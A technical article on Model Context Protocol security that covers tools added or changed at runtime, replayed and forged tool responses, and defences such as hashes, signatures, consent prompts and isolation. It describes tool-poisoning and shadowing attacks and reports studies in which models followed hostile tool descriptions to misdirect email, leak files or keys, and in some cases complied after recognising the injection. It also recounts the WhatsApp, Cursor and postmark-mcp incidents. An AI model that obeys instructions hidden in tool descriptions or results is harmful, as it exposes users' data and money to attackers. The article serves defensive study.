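# Tools added at runtime in the Model Context Protocol, with replayed and forged tool responses

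## How an MCP agent receives tools and results

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software, introduced by Anthropic in November 2024. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other programs to look up a bank balance, read a file or send an email at its request. MCP gives these programs a common way to offer their functions, called tools, and return the results. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and uses tools, step by step, to carry out a task for a person.

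An MCP agent acts on text from other people's software, first the tool descriptions and then the results. Anyone who controls either can steer the agent without changing the model.

### Host, client, server and model

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the roles of three pieces of software besides the model. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a code editor. It creates a separate client to communicate with each server. The server offers the tools, and can be a program on the user's own computer or a company's service on the internet.

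The host decides which connections to allow, asks the user for consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the part it needs and, by design, cannot see into other servers. This separation restricts direct access between servers but does much less to limit their influence on each other, because the host combines text from all of them in one context for one model.

### Adoption and dated revisions

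The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in their July 28, 2026 release post that the Tier 1 SDKs, the official software kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, had close to half a billion downloads a month combined. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion total downloads. Downloads are only a rough indication of the number of users or agents, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

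The specification carries dates in place of version numbers. Each date marks the last change that broke compatibility with older software, as the Model Context Protocol versioning page explains. There are five revisions so far:

- 2024-11-05: Model Context Protocol (2024) described a stateful protocol, in which client and server kept a session open across messages.
- 2025-03-26: Model Context Protocol (2025) added authorization based on OAuth 2.1 (a standard for giving a program limited access to an account), a new HTTP transport and tool annotations.
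- 2025-06-18: Model Context Protocol (2025) added structured tool output and elicitation, by which a server asks the user for more information partway through a task.
- 2025-11-25: Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) introduced experimental support for long-running tasks and a new way for clients to identify themselves to authorization servers.
- 2026-07-28: Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removed sessions, so that every request stands alone. This is the current revision.

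The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, in its update of November 2026, gives March 30, 2027 as the target for the next one.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a bank runs an MCP server with a tool that reports an account balance, and a user has connected an assistant to it. The client and the server exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, the format that Model Context Protocol (2026) prescribes, in which each request has a method name and an id and the response repeats the id. The client first sends a request with the method `tools/list`. The server answers with its tool definitions, and the one for the balance tool might look like this:

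```json
{
  "name": "get_balance",
  "description": "Return the current balance of one of the user's accounts",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "account": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["account"]
  }
}
```

A tool definition is the name, description, schemas and annotations that a server uses to present a tool to the client and the model. The input schema above requires the model to supply an account name. A server can add an output schema, which describes the form of the result, and annotations, which are hints such as "this tool only reads data". The host puts the definitions into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing its next output.

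The user now asks whether there is enough money for Friday's rent. *Tools*, the page of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision that covers this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks the tool and fills in the arguments. Here it picks `get_balance` and fills in "household" as the account.

The host may, but need not, ask the user to approve a call before the client sends anything. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol uses SHOULD for human approval, which marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason, rather than the MUST used for obligations. The November 2025 revision of the protocol's *Tools* page had the same wording, and the working draft keeps it.

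The MCP specification requires servers to validate their inputs, control access and sanitize their outputs, and it requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But it only recommends the steps that would protect a user against a bad server, which are asking the user for confirmation, showing the arguments before they are sent, and checking the result before the model reads it. Mohiuddin goes further in an Internet-Draft on MCP security (a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force) and writes that the specification has no normative security requirements at all, which is too strong if read literally.

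If the user agrees, or if nobody asks, the client sends the call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_balance",
    "arguments": { "account": "household" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the account and responds:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Household account: 2,140.00 EUR" }
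    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

A real request under the July 2026 revision also includes metadata on the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool, such as one that pays the rent. The id is a simple counter that pairs this response with its request. It gives no evidence of who wrote the sentence about 2,140 euros, or when.

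### Definitions and results are both text to the model

A language model reads a single sequence of text that contains the host's instructions, the user's question, every tool definition and every earlier result. Hosts usually mark where each piece comes from, and developers train models to respect the marks, but nothing enforces this. In a post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) concede that models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

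A tool definition can therefore have an effect before anyone calls the tool, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out. Suppose the description of `get_balance` included a sentence about how the model should handle payments. The model would read it as soon as the host loaded the list, and might follow it later while using another company's payment tool, even if it never called `get_balance`. The user would probably not know, since applications don't normally display the instructions the model sees. The software developer Simon Willison noted this in April 2025, when he wrote about attacks of this kind that the security firm Invariant Labs had described. An approval prompt is a weak remedy. In an example from Trail of Bits, a developer working in an unfamiliar programming language is unlikely to notice a harmful addition to a command that otherwise looks right.

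The volume of text makes inspection even harder. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers observed in August 2026 that if a server has a hundred tools, the model receives all hundred definitions before the user asks a question. A person who wanted to vet those definitions would have to read all of them too.

Results reach the model later, through the same channel as tool definitions. A result may contain an instruction, such as a statement that the user must confirm their identity on a linked page before the bank will release funds. It may also mislead without one. If the balance is really 140 euros and the result gives 2,140, the model can reason correctly and still send a payment that bounces. A filter that looks for suspicious commands won't catch the false balance.

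MCP covers the exchange of context. Model Context Protocol documentation states that the protocol does not dictate what an application does with that context afterwards, so two hosts can connect to the same server, load the same definitions and give their users quite different protection.

### Registration, redefinition, replay and forgery

Runtime registration means adding a tool to an agent that is already running. For example, a bank adds `transfer_money` to its server, the client fetches the new list of tools, perhaps after a notification from the server, and the agent can now transfer money. This is an ordinary feature, and the protocol's July 2026 revision expressly allows the set of tools to change over time. It becomes a security problem when the wrong person adds the tool, or when nobody reviews it before the model uses it.

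Redefinition after approval, which security researchers call a rug pull, is a change to a tool that the user has already accepted. The bank's `get_balance` might get a new description that also asks for the user's card number. Or the definition might stay identical while the code behind it starts copying account details to a stranger. Both count as redefinition, but only the first changes what the client receives from `tools/list`.

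Replay means reusing a message that was valid when first sent, at a time or in a setting where it should no longer count. For example, a bank's server correctly reports a balance of 2,140 euros on Monday. By Friday the user has spent most of it, but someone delivers the bank's genuine Monday response again as the answer to Friday's question. Requests can also be replayed. If a genuine order to pay the landlord arrives twice, the rent could be paid twice.

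A forged response is a result with a false origin or false content that the agent accepts as the tool's true output. For example, someone between the bank and the user might write "9,800 euros" and pass it off as the bank's message, which makes the origin false. The bank's own server might also return 9,800 when its records show 140, in which case only the content is false.

The model cannot tell these last cases apart, since a stale balance and an invented one are both plausible but wrong. They need different defences, however. Proof that the bank wrote the message would expose the interceptor's 9,800 euros but not Monday's 2,140, because the bank did write that one. Checks on tool changes have a similar gap. A client can compare an altered definition with the version that the user approved, but a tool that first appeared on Wednesday has no earlier version to compare it with.

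### Where an attacker can stand

What an attacker can do to the balance tool depends on where they are. There are five positions to consider.

- The server's operator writes the definitions and produces the results, so every kind of misuse above is open to them. A remote operator can change a description at will or on a timer without any action by the victim, according to Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*. With a local server the user has to install a package update first, which gives a chance to inspect the change, though Schneider thinks few people take it. An operator can also mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files.
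- Someone who has compromised the server gains much the same powers, and with them the reputation of an honest operator. The bank's name and address are still correct. If the signing keys are on the same machine, the intruder can use those too.
- An interceptor sits between client and server and can read, alter, withhold or repeat messages if nothing protects them. This could be a stranger on an open network, but it could also be somebody in charge of a legitimate relay. Companies often route MCP traffic through gateways, and under the earlier revisions, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate recounts, gateways had to inspect the contents of messages in order to route them.
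- Another client of the same server has no access to the victim's connection, but may reach data that the server keeps for the victim. Under the July 2026 revision a server that has to remember something between calls gives the model a handle, an ordinary string such as a basket number, to repeat in later calls. On a server without a login, anyone who learns the handle can use it. The Model Context Protocol guidance is to make such handles hard to guess and short-lived, and, where there is a login, to check on every call that the caller has a right to the handle.
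- The author of content that a tool fetches needs no access to the protocol at all. A stranger sends the user one cent with an instruction in the payment reference, and a later call that lists recent transactions reports the reference word for word. The server has behaved correctly. Researchers have demonstrated this route with a calendar, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol recount: an attacker's text in an event description, a server that read the calendar and a tool that could run code were enough.

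The fifth position is easy to underrate because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The maintainers also conclude that risk depends on the whole session. A tool that reads a calendar does little harm alone, but it can do much more when the same model can also run programs.

### Hashes, signatures and what they prove

Most proposals for defending MCP rest on a few standard devices from cryptography.

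A hash is a short value that a public formula computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and with a sound formula nobody can in practice construct two different texts that share a hash. A client that has kept the hash of the approved `get_balance` definition can therefore hash the current definition and compare the two values to check whether the definition has changed. A hash sent with a message offers much less protection, because an interceptor who rewrites the message can compute a new hash to match.

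A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key. The sender computes a value from the message and the key, and the receiver uses the same key to check it. HMAC, the usual form, computes the value with a hash function. An interceptor without the key cannot produce a matching value for an altered balance. But the sender and receiver both hold the key, so either could have computed the value, and the user could not use it to prove to a court that the bank had reported 2,140 euros.

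A digital signature uses separate keys for signing and checking. The bank signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that it is unchanged. The check still depends on having the right public key. If an attacker persuades the client to accept a different public key as the bank's, any signature made with the matching private key will pass.

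Neither a signature nor a MAC stops replay, since Monday's signature on Monday's balance is still valid on Friday. To prevent replay, the message must include something that ties it to a particular request or time. A nonce is a value meant for a single use. The client can put a fresh random nonce in each request and refuse any response that does not contain it, or a receiver can remember the nonces it has seen and reject a repeat. An expiry time sets the moment after which a message is no longer valid. The receiver then has nothing to remember, but a balance that is valid for five minutes can be replayed for five minutes, and the sender's and receiver's clocks have to agree. Many systems use both, so that a receiver can forget a nonce once its message has expired. The signature or MAC has to cover the nonce and the expiry time as well as the balance, or an attacker can replace them with new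 ones.

### What an encrypted connection guarantees

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption behind every `https` address, combines several of these devices. When the client connects to the bank's server, the server presents a certificate, which is a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name, signed by an organisation the client already trusts. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on fresh secret keys for that connection. After that, an interceptor cannot read the messages or alter them unnoticed. An interceptor also cannot replay an encrypted message within the connection, because each message has its place in a numbered sequence. An optional fast-start mode in the newest version has weaker protection against replay.

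These protections apply only between the points where encryption starts and ends. If a company's gateway decrypts traffic to inspect it, the client's secure connection ends at the gateway, and whoever runs the gateway can change a balance before passing it on. After decryption, the response is plain JSON with no proof of origin, so a program that stores it can replay it days later. A local server that communicates with the host through standard input and output does not use TLS.

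Even when the connection is encrypted end to end, the certificate only ties a key to a name, and the balance can still be wrong. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles the bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and TLS will then protect his invented balances from tampering. It will also protect false data from an intruder on the bank's own machine, or a stranger's payment reference that the bank repeats. Of the five attackers, TLS defends against only the interceptor.

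## A new tool appears in a running agent

A server can have legitimate reasons to change its tools while an agent is running. Speakeasy's *Dynamic tool discovery in MCP*, a software vendor's guide, suggests hiding tools when a user's login expires and offering different ones to users with different permissions. In *MCP*, a feature request on the forum for the code editor Cursor, users described other patterns. A server can start with a single tool that lists what else is available and add the rest on request, so the model doesn't have to read dozens of definitions it may never need. It can also check what kind of project a programmer has open and add only the tools that fit.

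A hostile tool can arrive in the same way, from a server that the user approved when it offered nothing more dangerous than `get_balance`.

### From the notification to the first call

Suppose the bank adds `transfer_money` to its server while the user's assistant is running. Under the July 2026 revision, the tool reaches the model as follows.

1. The client has already subscribed to changes by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set to true. The response is a stream that stays open. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server must acknowledge the subscription before it sends anything else on the stream, and it may send only the kinds of notification that the client requested.
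2. The server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`. The message includes the id of the subscription but names no tool, and it looks the same whether the server has added, altered or removed one.
3. The client sends `tools/list` again and receives the current list. To find out what is new, the host has to compare this list with the previous one. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, inspected the code of eleven agent frameworks, the software kits from which developers build agents, and found none that makes this comparison.
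4. The host puts the new definition into the model's context, where its description can start to influence the model.
5. The user asks to pay the rent, the model picks `transfer_money`, and the client sends the call, with or without a prompt to the user.

The host's best chance to stop a hostile description comes after the list arrives and before the model reads it. The specification recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model can use, but it doesn't require them to wait for the user's consent at this point.

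Hosts also react differently to the notification. The code editor Zed fetches the new tools automatically, as Sørnes and Zubiaga explain in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, servers can update their tools without reconnecting. But the Cursor forum post reports that both Cursor's command-line version and Claude Code ignored the notification, so a new tool appeared only after a restart. The two accounts of Claude Code may describe different versions. Ignoring the notification only delays a hostile tool, because the host loads the same list when it restarts.

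### Approval per server and approval per tool

If the user approved the bank's server as a whole when it offered only `get_balance`, that approval also covers `transfer_money` when the server adds it later. The assistant can then empty the account, although the user only agreed to let it read the balance. If the host records approval for each tool separately, it has no approval for `transfer_money` and has to ask the user.

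Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four popular hosts and found that they ask the user before each tool call by default. The hosts also have an auto-run mode for users who find this tedious. One variant lets every tool on every configured server run without asking, so a new tool on one of those servers runs without approval too. The other variant covers only the tools and servers that the user has picked. Anthropic's Claude Code takes the narrower approach, with permission rules that refer to tools by their exact names, but it also has a mode in which a classifier decides most permission prompts for the user.

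Approving a tool by name does not help if the tool changes but keeps its name. Approval also comes too late to deal with the description, because the model has already read it. To prevent this, the host would have to show the user the full definition of `transfer_money` and add it to the context only after the user agrees.

### Subscriptions and shared lists in the July 2026 revision

The July 2026 revision adds the `subscriptions/listen` request, and clients now receive notifications of tool changes only if they subscribe. This reduces traffic but is a weak security measure. The specification only recommends that servers announce changes, so a hostile operator can add a tool without a notification, and a client that never subscribed will still pick up the tool the next time it fetches the list.

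Notifications can also get lost if the stream breaks. The official Python client does not receive them later or resubscribe on its own, according to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* reference page. The program using the client has to open a new stream and fetch the list again.

The revision also barred servers from varying their tool lists by connection. Previously, a server could show different tools in different sessions, so a client could not safely reuse a list from an earlier session. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, clients had to fetch the list again for every session even though most servers never change their tools. The list may still depend on the caller's authorization, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

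A server can still show payment tools only to logged-in users, because the client sends the user's credentials with every request. But the new rule prohibits another legitimate use, in which a server starts with one tool and adds others when the model calls that tool.

A company's security team can also fetch the list with the same permissions as an employee and should see the same tools, which is a modest security benefit. A dishonest server could still send the employee a different list, and neither side would notice unless they compared the two.

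### How long a withdrawn tool stays visible

Servers must now also state how long clients may reuse a list. The `ttlMs` field gives this period in milliseconds. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines a stored list as fresh while

`now < t_received + ttlMs`

where `t_received` is the time at which the client received it. A second field, `cacheScope`, controls sharing. A "private" list is only for requests with the same authorization, while a gateway can store a single copy of a "public" list and give it to everyone.

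Suppose the client fetches the bank's tool list at 9:00 with a `ttlMs` of 3,600,000 (one hour). The *Caching* page for Model Context Protocol's official PHP kit uses this value in its example of a public tool list. At 9:05 the bank finds a flaw in `transfer_money` and withdraws it.

| Situation | The client may use the old list until |
|---|---|
| The client has subscribed and receives the notification | about 9:05 |
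| The client has not subscribed, or the notification gets lost | 10:00 |
| As above, but the new fetch at 10:00 fails | a later fetch succeeds |
| A gateway stored the list at 9:00 and passes it to a new client at 9:59 with the original `ttlMs` | 10:59 |

In the last case, the client counts a full hour from when it receives the gateway's copy, so the tool stays visible for almost two hours after the bank withdrew it.

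If the bank has also disabled the tool on its server, a call to it fails, and the client may respond to the error by fetching the list early. A hostile description is worse because it can do harm without a call to the tool. An intruder who controls the bank's server for ten minutes could send a poisoned list with a `ttlMs` of a week. Even if the bank cleaned its server within the hour, clients that received no notification could go on using the poisoned list.

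*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced both fields, considers a malicious server that sets an excessive `ttlMs` and judges the risk minimal, because clients can ignore the value or fetch again if they suspect a change. But in the intruder's case, the client has no reason to suspect one. A fixed upper limit is more dependable. The official Python client caps `ttlMs` at 24 hours and never uses an expired list when a new fetch fails, as Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page explains. The Python server kit sets `ttlMs` to 0 by default, which makes withdrawals take effect quickly but lets new tools in just as quickly.

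Even with a fresh tool list, a model may request a tool that has been removed. Li and Gao removed a server and then continued an earlier conversation in which the model had used it. The model sometimes found no suitable tool in the current list and requested the old one, which it found in the conversation history. None of the four hosts checked whether the tool still existed before trying to call it.

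### Tests of four hosts

Li and Gao ran their experiments in four hosts, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, with servers they wrote themselves. They used three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, of which Claude Desktop supports only Claude Sonnet 4. They repeated each experiment five times with each of the ten host-model pairs. Five runs are enough to show that an attack can work, but too few to measure its success rate reliably. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

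One experiment tested tool shadowing, in which one tool's name or description changes how the model uses another server's tool. The attacker's server offered a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also included the false claim that the real recipient of any message sent with `send_email` was an address belonging to the attacker. When the user asked the assistant to email someone, the model called an honest server's `send_email` tool with the attacker's address, without ever calling the adding tool.

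The attack worked in most settings in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, but failed once with GPT-4o in Windsurf. These hosts passed on the model's arguments without checking them. Claude Desktop was the only host that checked arguments, and it did so inconsistently. It sometimes blocked the call with a message about a usage policy violation, and sometimes displayed the message but made the call anyway.

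Users had little chance of catching the error. By default, every host except Cline collapsed the details of a call into a short summary, so the user would see that the email had been sent, but not where.

Cursor adds the server's name to the start of each tool's name to distinguish tools that share a name. But when Li and Gao connected two servers that each had a `send_email` tool, Cursor ignored this prefix and always called the tool listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor acknowledged the report and classified the behaviour as a functional issue.

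Li and Gao also tested descriptions containing instructions to misuse the host's own tools, for example to read a file containing a private key and hand over the contents. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all five runs in every host. GPT-4o complied in four of five runs in Cursor, two in Cline and one in Windsurf. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noted that the instructions looked abnormal but followed them anyway.

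Easily recognised hostile descriptions seem to be rare in public listings. The researchers scanned servers from four registries for suspicious phrases and labels and found 18, most of which were demonstrations. Such a scan misses attacks written in ordinary language and any that a server adds later.

### How often models follow hostile descriptions

MCPTox, a benchmark published in August 2025, was an early systematic measurement. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that it had 1,348 malicious test cases built on 45 real servers and 353 real tools. The 20 agent setups tested generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, but MCPTox counted attempted calls and did not execute them.

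Shaikh and Montaruli ran the calls, combining 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups (the eleven frameworks, plus OpenAI's programming interface used directly). In each test, the agent had access to a hostile server and an honest one with tools for files and web requests. A file in the agent's workspace contained a secret. The user's request was harmless, and most scenarios hid the attack in a tool description. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent sent a call that served the attacker's purpose or if their web server, which stood in for the attacker's, recorded contact.

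The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid tests, or 22.9%. In 255 of these, or 2.8% of all valid tests, the secret was confirmed to have reached the attacker's web server. That figure understates the danger, because in another 1,067 cases the agent called a tool on the hostile server itself, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

The attack success rate varied widely by model: 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. This complicates MCPTox's finding that more capable models are more exploitable. Anthropic's newer generation of models did much better than its older one, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, with a success rate of 43.7% compared with 21.6%. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is how much effort each company puts into training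 its models to resist such attacks. As before, recognising an attack did not guarantee resisting it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

The figures are stable, since a second full run changed the overall rate by just 0.1 percentage points, but they are a limited measure of what happens when a tool arrives mid-session. The 3.8% success rate for "dynamic registration" comes from a scenario whose description only claims that a registration is taking place. The 13.9% for "semantic shadowing" likewise comes from a description that refers to the mechanism, so neither figure measures the success of a tool that actually appears in a running agent. All tests consisted of a single user request, and the attacks came from published techniques that some models may have seen in training.

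The frameworks offered little protection. Nine of the twelve setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none contained a deliberate defence against hostile descriptions. The researchers sent five reports of the problem to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was not the place for validation, and Microsoft pointed out that it tells developers in the AutoGen documentation to treat MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said the host was responsible for reviewing tool calls.

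### Consent, separate namespaces and isolated conversations

The ability to change tool lists at runtime is worth keeping because it lets a server withdraw a faulty tool and match its tools to a user's permissions. The question is how much a host can limit the danger from added tools.

The most direct defense is for the host to ask the user for consent to each new tool before the model reads its definition. People get tired of prompts and click through them, which is a serious problem when the host asks about every call. New tools should be much rarer than calls if, as the Model Context Protocol proposal states, most servers never change their tools. A single question when `transfer_money` first appears is a small burden. The host should show the complete description, because a user-friendly summary would leave out the dangerous part.

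A user can still approve a malicious tool description that hides its purpose well, and automatic scanning provides only limited help. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they contained legitimate instructions about when to use a related tool.

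Asking the user to approve each call is still useful as a second check, but how useful depends on what the host displays. In the email attack, the call goes to a trusted tool, so the user will approve it if the prompt shows only that the assistant wants to use `send_email`. The user needs to see the recipient of an email, or the account number and amount of a bank transfer.

Namespaces, which add a server identifier to every tool's name, solve a narrower problem. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends them for hosts that combine several servers, but warns against using the name a server gives itself as the identifier, since two servers can pick the same name. The host therefore has to assign the identifier. It must then send each call to the server identified, which Cursor failed to do.

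Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, goes further by rejecting duplicate tool names at registration. This blocked all 14 scenarios (250 tests) in which the hostile server copied a legitimate tool's name, and lowered the framework's overall attack success rate to 16.6%. But attacks succeeded in 25% of the remaining tests (123 of 492). Namespaces don't prevent shadowing, because a description can refer to another server's tool by its full name, including the prefix.

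Isolation prevents shadowing if the host gives each server its own conversation with a separate context. A currency converter's description cannot change a bank transfer if the model handling the transfer never reads that description. Neither Li and Gao nor Shaikh and Montaruli tested this arrangement, but it removes the shared context on which shadowing depends. The host's own tools would also have to be kept out of the conversation, because a hostile description can otherwise get the model to read the user's files with them, as happened in Li and Gao's tests.

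But isolation takes away much of what people want from an agent. An assistant that looks up an invoice on one server and pays it through another needs both in the same conversation. Isolation makes the most sense for tools that can move money or expose private data, and for servers the user has just added.

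## Tools changed after approval: the WhatsApp, Cursor and Postmark cases

A host that asks the user to approve every new tool can still miss changes made to a tool after approval. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a paper that proposes a defence against such changes, gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". After the user approves it, the provider alters it to also search the Documents folder for files with financial keywords and upload them. The name and version number stay the same, so a client that ties approval to them doesn't ask again.

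An approval can become out of date when a tool's definition changes, when the code behind the same definition changes, or when a change in the host's configuration starts a different program under the same name. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP, groups changed descriptions, redirected addresses and altered code together as rug pulls. But these changes leave traces in different places, so a check that catches one can miss the others.

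### WhatsApp: a changed definition

In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using an agent connected to two servers. One was legitimate and let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers had written the other, which offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The firm's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) includes a recording of the attack in the code editor Cursor.

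The user approved the fact tool based on a harmless one-line description, which the server sent the first time it ran. The second time, the server sent a new description, in which the attacker told the model to redirect any WhatsApp message to a number the attacker controlled and to add the user's earlier messages to it, supposedly for technical reasons. This is tool shadowing, as in Li and Gao's email test, but here the instruction arrived after the approval.

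When the user next sent a message, the model called the legitimate server's `send_message` tool with the attacker's number and the stolen text. The attack did not require the model to call the fact tool. Invariant Labs says the attack leaked the user's entire chat history if that history was in the model's context. The fact tool's description asked for the result of an earlier request to list chats, so the attacker could get only what the agent had already loaded.

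Cursor asked the user for confirmation before sending, but the dialog showed a bare phone number and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". The rest of the text was out of view to the right, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. The host could have detected the change more easily than the user, because it had received both versions of the description and could have compared them. Running the hostile server in a sandbox would not have helped, since the server only supplied text. Invariant Labs notes that an attacker could send the altered description only for a short time or to selected users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

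This was a demonstration with no outside victim. The report contains no mention of a fix by a host's developer. Invariant Labs advised caution with untrusted servers and promoted its own scanner, MCP-Scan.

The researchers then tried the attack without a hostile server by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained the instruction. The agent leaked the user's contacts, but only after the researchers reworked the text to look like part of the tool's own output. They suspect models are less likely to follow instructions in tool results than in tool descriptions. If so, an attacker gains more from changing a tool's description than from planting the same words in a result.

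### Cursor: a changed launch configuration

To use a local server, the host has to know which program to start. Cursor can read this from a configuration file in the project's folder, where an entry for the bank's server might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "bank": {
      "command": "bank-mcp-server",
      "args": ["--read-only"]
    }
  }
}
```

The command and its arguments determine what the computer runs, and the word "bank" is only a label. Programmers usually share a project through a repository, which syncs the files between them, so anyone with write access can change this entry for the whole team.

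Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but tied the approval only to the entry's label. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported this flaw for the security firm Check Point in *CVE-2025-54136*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In their test, an attacker added an entry with a harmless command to a project, and the victim opened the project and approved the entry. The attacker then kept the label but replaced the command with one that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Cursor ran the new command every time the victim opened the project, without asking for approval again.

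The attack did not depend on the model, because Cursor ran the command as soon as it tried to start the server. A colleague who reviewed changes to the repository could have noticed the new command. Cursor could also have detected the change if it had kept a copy of the approved entry.

The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 and, quoting Cursor's advisory, explains that an attacker needs to change the file in a shared repository or on the victim's own machine. Someone with write access to a repository can do damage in other ways, such as by tampering with the program the team is building, but the Cursor flaw made it easier to do damage because the victim only had to open the project.

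Charikov and colleagues demonstrated the harm on a test machine. The security firm Tenable states that attackers did not exploit the flaw before its disclosure. This statement does not cover later attacks on people who had not updated.

Check Point told Cursor about the problem on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. Cursor did not mention the flaw in the release notes, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt. They published their report on August 5.

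The new prompt protects only the configuration file. If the bank's server sends a new description for `get_balance`, the file does not change, so the prompt does not appear.

### Postmark: changed code behind the same definition

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, a developer unconnected with the company published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. According to Koi Security, the firm that exposed the package, the developer had copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server from GitHub. Postmark said that it had no involvement and had not published its server on npm. Users therefore approved an email tool that they could easily mistake for the official one.

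The early versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind copy (BCC) field of every email. Koi Security reports that nothing else changed, so the client would have received the same tool definition as before.

The model could not detect the theft, because it filled in the usual arguments and the server sent the email and correctly reported success. A confirmation prompt would not have helped, because the server added the extra recipient after the user had approved the call. In the WhatsApp case, a user could have scrolled to the stolen text, whereas in the Postmark case the evidence was in the logs of sent email and in the package's code, where Koi Security's automated scanner flagged the new version.

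The reported dates indicate that this package was clean for about two days before it began stealing email. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded it on September 15 and released version 1.0.16, the malicious one, on September 17, and that it had 1,643 downloads in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi Security's report to September 25, about eight days after the theft began. All the clean versions (Koi Security counts fifteen) must have appeared within the first two days. Koi Security writes that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but the dates do not support such a long history for this package. Its figure of 1,500 downloads a week may be right for one week, but the package did not keep up that rate for many weeks.

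The estimates of harm are weaker still. Koi Security estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day from 300 organisations. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, that each was a separate organisation and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The firm presents this as guesswork, and the true number could be much smaller if many downloads were automated. Postmark says the package was stealing users' emails, but neither company names a victim or counts the messages taken.

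After Koi Security contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads but left installed copies running, so users had to remove the package themselves. Both companies also advised users to search their email logs and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email. More than one version contained the malicious code. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a registry scan, also flags version 1.0.18 as malware.

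### Where each change is visible

The three cases differ in what an observer on the user's computer could have compared with an earlier copy.

| Case | Tool definition | Launch configuration | Server's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cursor | Not involved, as the command ran first | Changed | A different program |
| Postmark | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless it named a version | Changed |

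In the WhatsApp case, the server's code did not have to change because it contained both descriptions from the start. Someone reading the code could have found the hostile description, but comparing the code before and after the attack would have shown no difference. In the Cursor case, the launch command changed. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, the page for a small security tool that compares tool descriptions, acknowledges that the tool would miss this change because it doesn't check the launch command.

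### Why a remote server needs no update

The code of a local server such as `postmark-mcp` is on the user's computer, but for a remote server the computer stores only an address. The operator can replace the program behind that address at any time, and the client's next request goes to the new program. The configuration file stays the same, and if the new program sends the same tool definitions, the change can show up only in the results of calls.

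*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign that used a remote server called `productivity-suite`, with one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after three, began to return definitions and prompts that told the agent to search the user's computer for access keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the tools once or twice would have seen only the harmless version. An operator who is already trying to steal credentials can ignore the July 2026 rule against changing a tool list as a side effect of other requests.

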